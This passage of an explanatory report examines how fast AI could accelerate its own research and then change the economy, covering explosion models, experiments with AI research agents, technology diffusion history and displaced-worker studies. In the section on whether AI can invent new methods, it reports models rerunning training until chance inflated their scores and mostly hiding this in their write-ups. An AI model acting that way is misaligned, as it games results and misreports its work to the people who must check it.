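- **Capability:** rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research labour) > 1

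Research labour appears in both because past progress depended on AI companies hiring more and more people. For progress to sustain itself, the improvements have to supply that growth in labour instead.

He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. These are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days after 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a figure for capability of 3.45.

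Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, so he stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that the efficiency figure was lower than the capability figure in 80% of simulations. If that's right, the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run is a bigger obstacle than the tasks AI can't do. Faster growth in time horizons would barely change the outcome, since it raises only the capability figure.

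I would put less weight on the 3.45 than its size suggests.

It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones, and that research consists of tasks like METR's. Choosing what to study may be hard for reasons other than length, and the human share could then stop shrinking. Even then, a 370-fold limit would leave room for a large temporary acceleration.

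The efficiency figure is no more certain. The growth rates in Tadepalli's sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and using those values alone would give ratios of 0.10 and 1.36. The highest rate is based on the falling price of openly available models on a single science benchmark over about a year and a half.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look too likely. Two other omissions probably make it look too unlikely. The model counts AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as more efficient at that task, and it can't represent fully automated research because people always keep some share of the work.

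### Help from outside software

A software loop too weak to sustain itself might still keep going with help from other industries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field can speed up research in others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

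In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the equations go to infinity. Far more capable AI would arrive before that point.

The research organisation Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements, but they are higher for the slower loops. If software alone isn't enough, a takeoff would most likely still happen, but over years.

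### Work that has to happen in sequence

Suppose a research project takes people a year and includes ten one-week experiments, each designed using the results of the previous one. The project will take at least ten weeks no matter how many AI researchers work on it. Only shorter or fewer experiments would reduce that minimum.

Standard growth models allow for duplicated effort, but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements.

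He therefore adds *parallelization technology* to the model, the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. If these tools improve as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

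This weakens the argument based on *r*. In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. He nevertheless thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion.

AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. Every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs, so far more AI researchers than human ones could usefully work at once. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, but today's are much less varied than human teams.

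Training runs impose a similar delay. Ten three-month runs in a row take two and a half years, so training time could stretch a takeoff from months to a few years, but hardly to decades. Chan and colleagues mention two ways to reduce this delay, though they don't know how far either can go. Developers could repeatedly improve the same model after its initial training, or train more efficiently so that each level of capability takes less time to reach.

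### Data

People may struggle to write useful training examples for AI that is already better than they are. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make data shortages less serious.

Scarce data might make a takeoff uneven rather than stop it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as improving AI on research benchmarks, from the *broad* ones that matter for most economically valuable work. AI could improve quickly at research on itself and much more slowly at jobs where feedback comes from patients, customers or machinery. The takeoff would then be slow for most workers even if it were fast for AI companies.

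### Can AI invent a new method?

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project, including coming up with the ideas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work.

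They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they dropped good ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

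AI reviewers had spotted many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI with a more objective measure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a technique for improving a model after its initial training. The researchers compared the gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

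On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced that to 15%, which Sol seems to have reached by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, although their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. They mostly hid this in their write-ups, so people had to check everything.

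Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but gave up after several bad results. Having the right idea was not enough, which suggests that the models are weak at carrying out research as well as at coming up with original ideas.

These tests cover only three research questions. SDPO is also a demanding standard, since most human attempts at a new method aren't notable successes. In the other experiment, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Chan and colleagues give counterexamples: AI has produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety problem, and in some situations it predicts more accurately which research ideas will work.

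The weakness may not last, either. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train better researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but both of their papers were poor, so they can't tell whether the reviewers recognized bad research or would have rejected any paper. They also don't know how much of leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from steadily improving well-defined measures, which AI already does well, poor judgement would matter much less.

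### Delay or dead end?

The feedback loop doesn't yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, though that figure has been rising.

Training runs and experiments that have to happen in sequence would mainly cause delay. They limit how soon each round of improvement can follow the last, but each round can still bring a large gain. Poor research judgement would also cause only a delay if training can fix it. If training can't, people will remain the bottleneck, and progress will eventually slow to the pace they can support.

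Even with fully automated research, either of two limits could stop a software intelligence explosion outright. Efficiency might grow too slowly to supply the extra AI researchers that each further improvement needs, or those researchers might need more experiments at near-frontier scale. In either case, faster progress would require more or better chips, and the step beyond human-level AI could take many years.

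Tadepalli considers the growth rate of efficiency the most valuable thing to measure. In his simulations, knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. But even a precise historical figure would come from years when computing power was growing, a weakness it would share with the estimates of *r*.

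A controlled experiment could avoid that problem. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence, and Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. The most informative version would also hold computing power for experiments constant, measure how quickly efficiency improves, and check that the improvements still work in a frontier model. If ten times as many AI researchers barely changed the pace, a fast takeoff would have to wait for more chips. If they made progress several times faster, and adding more kept helping, most of the remaining obstacles would be delays.

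## How long does it take for AI capability to change the economy?

Suppose an AI model can handle every call that the 100 agents in an electricity supplier's call centre receive. The supplier still has to connect the model to its billing system, decide which refunds it may approve, and write down the unofficial rules that experienced agents follow. Its lawyers need to know who is liable if the AI wrongly cuts off a customer who depends on a medical device. The regulator may insist that callers can always reach a human. Until the supplier has dealt with all this, most of the agents keep their jobs.

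Checking reliability can take a long time however capable the AI is. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents who each take 50 calls a day, or 5,000 calls in total. To be 95% confident that an AI makes a particular mistake in fewer than one call in 10,000, its supplier needs about 30,000 calls without that mistake, which takes six days at that centre. For a limit of one in a million, it needs about three million such calls, which takes 20 months. Using recorded calls would shorten the trial, but they can't show how customers will react to the AI.

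Firms also need equipment before AI can do physical work. An AI that can explain how to repair a power line can't make the repair itself until someone builds a robot that can reach the line.

### Why might it take decades?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They expect the change to be as large as the one electricity brought. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the essay, explains, they divide the process into four stages:

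- **Invention:** researchers find new methods, such as better ways to train models.
- **Innovation:** companies turn those methods into products.
- **Adoption:** people and firms start using the products.
- **Diffusion:** organisations, laws and social norms change to suit them.

The early stages also depend on the later ones, because developers learn from real use. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after only three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but they practiced on real roads, and it took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many uses of AI to develop like self-driving cars. One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and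 gave doctors too many false alarms.

Faster progress in the laboratory wouldn't remove these delays. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows the consequences of the delay. Earlier software has also sped up the easiest parts of many jobs, so AI often speeds up a step that wasn't a bottleneck. In law, some of the gain may be lost because both sides use AI to produce more work for each other.

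They also distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which requires them to make real use of it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but almost a year after it first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Most of the American doctors in a 2024 survey said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

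The example of thinking models can also support the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so one product update changed a habit that users had kept for a year. Some barriers that look like human inertia may be faults in the product, and better AI could remove those quickly. Laws and liability are a different kind of barrier, and they are the strongest reason to expect change to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. They want institutions to keep people in control of AI, which would itself slow its spread. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

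### How long did earlier technologies take?

AI is usually compared to the electrification of factories, and Narayanan makes this comparison in a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half.

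The design of factory buildings caused much of the delay. A steam engine drove every machine through long shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large motor, which saved some fuel. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the floor in the order of the work. That often required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap one that still made money. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these smaller motors.

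Computers took about as long to show up in productivity. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that electricity and computers changed the economy over 50 years.

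The broadest evidence comes from Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That average includes poor countries that got railways or telephones long after rich ones, so it isn't a forecast for AI in the United States. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

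Productivity can appear to fall while firms reorganise. A firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a day might move ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, which cuts output to 90. The ten are building something valuable, but the statistics don't count it as output, so the same workforce appears less productive. Two years later the redesign is complete, all 100 workers return to production, and they make 120 units a day. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting level, roughly in the shape of a J.

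Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity in 2017 by 15.9%. The J-curve makes early AI results hard to interpret, because disappointing figures could mean either that firms are investing in a large future gain or that AI isn't helping them much.

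### Would AGI spread faster?

AGI could help with its own installation, whereas the electric motor couldn't help the owners of steam-age factories redesign them. It could read the supplier's manuals, listen to old calls, ask the agents who took them about their unofficial rules, and write the software that connects it to the billing system. Firms already know how to bring in remote workers, who often start within weeks with only a laptop and a set of passwords. Second Thoughts similarly argues that earlier technologies required firms to restructure jobs around them, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to the job.

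AI workers can also share what they learn. A vendor that has installed its AI at one electricity supplier could reuse much of the work at the next.

Some firms may adopt AI slowly, but competitors could force them to speed up. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies willing to break rules could adopt AI first and take business from the rest. This pressure should be strongest where office labour makes up most of the cost. A translation agency could halve its prices by replacing its translators with AI, but an electricity supplier that replaced its call centre would barely lower its customers' bills, which mostly pay for electricity and the network.

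These arguments make it unlikely that office work would need the four decades that factories took to become half electrified. Most offices already have the computers and connections they need, and AGI could do much of the reorganising. But it couldn't authorise itself to practise law or decide who pays for its mistakes. Using identical copies also creates a new risk for the supplier, because a fault in the AI could affect all 5,000 calls a day, whereas one careless human agent affects 50. A sensible supplier would therefore want more evidence before replacing all the centre's staff than before hiring one person.

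The supply of chips could also limit how many AI workers firms can use. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the United States alone has more than 160 million people in work. That estimate could be ten times too high or too low, so chips might limit adoption severely or hardly at all. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI workers, which is one way a fast takeoff could speed up adoption.

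The remote-worker argument is much weaker for physical work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives examples of tasks that people will probably still do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused elderly patient with dementia through the night. Even if AI solved the software for robots tomorrow, factories would still have to build the robots. If they built 100,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million only at the end of the tenth year. AI could help design better factories, but the first of them would still depend on existing machines, mines and builders.

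A short timeline could therefore affect office workers years before it affects electricians. For office work, a lag of several years seems more plausible to me than a few months or several decades. But we can't settle the question from history, because no earlier technology could do its own installation.

### How much do people use AI now?

By some measures, generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They also point out that most people used AI only occasionally. It accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125% to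 0.875%.

Use of generative AI at work grew quickly for a few months and then levelled off. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. The share using generative AI at work reached about 30% in early 2025, then stayed in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year, declining slightly towards the end. In the first wave, nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used it, compared with about a fifth of those who had finished high school but not college.

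The median user spent five hours a week using AI. If that were also the average, and users worked 40 hours a week, AI would be used in about 4.5% of all working hours. That share is higher than in 2024, but far below what would be expected in an economy reorganised around AI. Hartley and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect on job openings or layoffs.

Counting users also exaggerates how much AI has changed daily work. Only about a third of the users in the survey, or roughly one in eight American workers, used it every weekday. Adoption is lower in some other rich countries. In comparable surveys that Hartley and colleagues ran abroad in 2025, fewer than a quarter of workers in Italy, Canada and Japan used generative AI at work, compared with about 40% or more in Ireland, Britain and Australia.

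Surveys of workers may become a worse guide to how much work AI does as it improves, because they measure only how often people use it. If a firm replaced five invoice clerks with an AI agent, its remaining staff might report no change in their own use. A plateau in reported use therefore doesn't rule out rapid automation. A better measure would count the work that AI completes without anyone operating it.

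### Why might growth stay slow after most tasks are automated?

If AI could diagnose every electrical fault instantly but a person still had to drive out and repair the line, the supplier could fix faults only as fast as its repair crews could work. Economists call a task that limits output in this way a *weak link*. The more essential each task is, the more the slowest ones limit total output.

Jones and Tonetti work out how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks and nothing else changed. If *s* is the share of national income that those tasks account for and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then

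new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider AI that becomes infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output would then rise by only about 19% with an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple with 0.75.

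The history of computing is evidence for a low elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became so cheap that its total value shrank relative to everything else, as happens when other things are the bottleneck.

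Radiology is a smaller example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they do. As Jones points out, there are more radiologists today than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. This example fits today's AI better than AGI, which could do the rest of the job's cognitive work too.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth with a model in which automation produces more ideas, and those ideas make further automation possible. They set the pace by measuring how much faster machines have improved than people. Across American private business, the gap was at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If AI continues that pattern, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise be.

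They also try a much faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. So weak links don't rule out explosive growth, but they delay it until nearly all of them are gone. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) likewise argues that the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

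The slow case depends on some shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation partly by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also label the paper preliminary.

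Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects on different grounds. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out digital workers, which firms could create by buying more chips. The main drag on growth is that human labour improves slowly, and digital workers could directly reduce this drag.

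### Could investment remove the bottlenecks?

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, models a loop in which investment pays for chips and research, which make it possible to train more capable AI and run more digital workers. The digital workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

A hypothetical planner decides how much to invest so that people are as well off as possible in the long run. Building quickly costs extra. If *I* is the amount of new capital and *K* the existing stock, the bill is

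cost = *I* + *aI*² ÷ (2*K*)

Here *a* measures how hard it is to expand the stock quickly. If *a* is two years, enlarging the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the normal price, and doubling it in a year costs twice the normal price. The planner often pays the higher price because full automation would be worth so much, given that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year.

In Potlogea and Ho's model (*AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025), economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50% to 70%. They then added three obstacles: developers who can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors who aren't sure full automation is possible, and displaced workers who never find other work. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

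GATE's dates are not reliable enough to take literally. With its standard settings, the model put world growth at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. It also put the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for Stargate. The obstacles added to the model explained only part of the difference. Potlogea and Ho think the world may be investing too little, but they acknowledge that investors may see something the model leaves out.

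GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because its standard elasticity of substitution is about 0.61, twice theirs. The table uses GATE's formula to show the largest factor by which automation could multiply the economy's total labour input, even with unlimited digital workers.

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.3, displaced workers idle | Elasticity 0.3, displaced workers move to other tasks | Elasticity 0.61, displaced workers idle | Elasticity 0.61, displaced workers move to other tasks |
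|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 35 times | 345 times |

If displaced workers can move into the tasks that still need people, they raise the limit those tasks place on output. When AI has automated 90% of tasks, this makes the limit ten times as high. GATE normally assumes that all displaced workers move instantly.

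The crucial difference between the two models is how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated, rather than the elasticity. Potlogea and Ho found that much stricter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent explosive growth, and Jones and Tonetti get an explosion with an elasticity of 0.3 when machines improve fast enough. In GATE, enough computing power can automate any task, so investment can remove every bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that automation follows a pace they infer from the past and that fixed shares of output go to investment and research.

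Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* (2025) that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, when in practice it would often need robots. This assumption is easier to accept for accountants than for electricians. GATE also leaves out the time that firms take to adopt a technology, so digital workers start doing a task as soon as AI can do it profitably. Jones and Tonetti's estimates come from decades in which firms had to rebuild factories and reorganise offices, so their forecast already includes those delays. Neither model can therefore show whether AGI would spread faster than earlier technologies, because each assumes an answer to that question.

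## How fast can displaced workers move into other work?

The GATE model normally assumes that displaced workers start new jobs immediately. In practice, many need months to find any job and years to regain their old earnings, and some never do. The number who can move into other work within a year depends on which jobs disappear and which others are open.

### Do 65 million hires a year mean there are enough jobs?

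American employers hired roughly 65 million people in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and nearly as many left their jobs. Most of them quit, but employers laid off or dismissed about 20 million. If AI displaced two million workers a year, layoffs and dismissals would rise by only a tenth, which makes the problem look minor.

However, many hires refill a job that someone else has just left. Suppose ten hospitals employ 1,000 receptionists, and 300 leave in a typical year, many of them for the same job at another of the ten. The hospitals hire 300 replacements, so a receptionist who loses her job at one can usually find similar work nearby. If all ten hospitals replace their receptionists with AI, the 300 annual openings disappear along with the 1,000 jobs. Eliminating an occupation therefore displaces workers and also reduces the number of openings they could move into.

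The bureau's survey of displaced workers is a better guide. It counts people who had held a job for at least three years and lost it because their workplace closed or moved, their position was eliminated or there was too little work. About 2.6 million people lost such jobs between 2021 and 2023, or fewer than 900,000 a year. The labour market was strong for most of that period, and roughly two thirds of the displaced workers were working again in January 2024. But the survey doesn't measure adjustment capacity, because the economy may have been able to reabsorb far more workers than it did.

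### How much do displaced workers lose?

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) became the model for later research on job loss. It used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow workers who left their employer during the 1980s after at least six years there. It compared those who left shrinking firms with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to slip about three years before they left and dropped sharply when they did. Six years later, they were still earning an estimated 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs.

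Pennsylvania's heavy industry was in crisis at the time, so these earnings losses may be unusually large. Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek repeated the analysis for Connecticut in the 1990s and early 2000s and found losses of more than 30% at first and up to 15% after six years.

Part of the loss comes from skills that are worth little elsewhere. A hotel, for example, has no use for a call-centre agent's knowledge of one supplier's billing system. The loss also depends on how skilled the next job is. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites research in which displaced workers who moved to more skilled jobs caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did.

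Workers can lose earnings even when a technology increases demand for their occupation. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, Papanikolaou (2025) describes a study he co-wrote on American workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010. Technologies that raised demand for an occupation modestly lowered the earnings of people already in it, while new entrants earned more. The losses fell mainly on workers who were separated from their employers, often involuntarily. Job growth in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that its earlier workers are all right.

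These studies mostly follow people who had worked for the same employer for years, and who have more to lose than the average person among the 20 million laid off or dismissed each year. They are a reasonable guide to what would happen to an office clerk with fifteen years at one employer, but a poor one for a student who loses a summer job.

### What happened after the China shock?

Chinese imports put much of American manufacturing under pressure from the 1990s onwards, in what economists call the China shock. Consumers got cheaper toys, shoes and electronics, and some firms got cheaper equipment, according to a podcast from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2026). American companies that made the same goods lost out, and so did their workers.

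In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured how competition from Chinese imports affected American workers. They compared 722 local labour markets, some with many factories making goods that China exported and others with few. Falling American demand could also have hurt those factories, so the economists used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of Chinese competition. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to the imports. The affected places also had higher unemployment, lower labour-force participation and more people on disability benefits.

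A later estimate, which included losses at suppliers and local businesses, put the total at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is at most 200,000 a year, or about 1% of the layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary year. The damage was still severe because the losses repeatedly hit the same industries and towns.

The growth in Chinese imports levelled off around 2010, but a 2021 follow-up by Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment rates and incomes in the affected places were still depressed in 2019. In 2025 they and two co-authors used records of individual workers to show that the number of jobs in those places had risen above its old level, but few former factory workers had moved into the new jobs. Young adults and immigrants starting their first American jobs had taken most of those jobs, often in health care, education, shops and restaurants. Workers had also become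 less likely to leave the affected places, although standard economic models predict that people move to where the jobs are.

A town can therefore recover while most of its displaced workers do not. If the recovery takes twenty years, they may have retired by then.

### When does adjustment have to wait for a new generation?

Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar explain why economies take so long to adjust to some new technologies in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024). Existing workers can change occupation, or young people can learn different skills before they start work. Workers can switch quickly if the growing occupations need skills similar to their own. If the skills are very different, few older workers switch, and the economy adjusts slowly, as new cohorts replace them.

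By this reasoning, AI could cause either kind of transition. An accountant might learn to supervise AI accountants in weeks, since the AI can explain its own work. But if AI takes over most office work, the remaining jobs may be in nursing, construction or child care, which need very different skills.

Retirement can absorb more of an occupation's job losses when the occupation shrinks slowly. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year. If AI halves the number of jobs over 20 years, employment falls by about 3.4% a year, and retirements cover almost three quarters of the decline. If the same fall takes five years, employment drops by about 13% a year and retirements cover only a fifth. Employers can also avoid layoffs by not replacing people who quit, but people quit less often when they have no better job to go to. A hiring freeze also shifts some of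 the harm to young people looking for a first job.

The number of travel agents in the United States fell more slowly, by about 6% a year. According to American Compass' *What AI Might Mean for Workers*, it dropped by 70% between 2000 and 2020, then recovered to 30% below its 2000 level.

Young people can also avoid entering shrinking occupations. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses a model calibrated to American career histories and finds that changes in people's first choice of occupation soften automation's effect on relative wages. But it also finds that automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder. Students have to predict which careers will survive, and a four-year degree could take longer than a fast takeoff.

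### Does retraining work?

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Benjamin Hyman and colleagues used records of 1.6 million spells in federal job training programmes between 2012 and 2023 to compare trainees with similar people who received only help with their job search. Marginal Revolution's post of the same title (2025) gives the main results. Training raised the earnings of workers in AI-exposed occupations, but by 25% less than it raised those of less exposed workers. Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Hyman and colleagues estimate that workers in 25% to 40% of occupations can raise their pay by moving into more AI-intensive work.

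The comparison can't fully separate the effect of training from differences between the people who get it and those who don't. If a course taught nothing useful, but the people who enrolled were determined enough to earn $3,000 a year more than the comparison group anyway, the estimated return would still be $3,000 a year. Matching people by work history reduces this bias, but people with similar work histories can still differ in determination, health or whether they have been promised a job at the end of the course. Caseworkers may also steer training money towards people they expect to succeed. The study could instead understate the return if people with poor job prospects are more likely to enrol.

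Stronger research designs give mixed results:

- **Federal training:** a national experiment with an earlier version of the programme offered training funds to some job seekers at random. After 30 months, access to the funds had not clearly raised earnings. Many people in the comparison group trained anyway with other money, so the experiment may have missed some of the benefit.
- **Workers displaced by trade:** in earlier research, Hyman exploited the fact that some government investigators approve more applications for retraining and support than others. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the end.
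- **Training for particular industries:** Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomised evaluations of programmes that prepare people for jobs in specific industries and work closely with employers. Earnings rose by 12% to 34%. Most of the participants were low-paid job seekers, and the programmes screened applicants before the random draw, so the gains apply only to people who would pass the screening.

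Good training can help some people, but none of these studies shows that it would help millions at once. A certificate helps less when many applicants for the same job have it. In the study of AI-exposed workers, the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were struggling to fill jobs.

In a French experiment, Bruno Crépon and colleagues found that helping some job seekers can hurt others who compete with them. Levy Yeyati (2026) cites this result in *Too fast to adjust*, which models retraining with limited capacity. Crépon's team gave intensive job-search help to a larger share of young graduates in some areas than in others. Those who got help found stable work sooner, but partly at the expense of those who didn't. Simply comparing the two groups would have counted as gains jobs that had passed from one job seeker to another.

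### Which workers are best placed to move?

Many of the occupations most exposed to AI employ people with savings and broad skills. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre tried to measure how much this would help them if they lost their jobs. Their index of *adaptive capacity* covers 356 occupations with 95.9% of American workers, and combines four components:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's liquid wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses.
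- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local jobs:** how densely jobs are concentrated in the places where its workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

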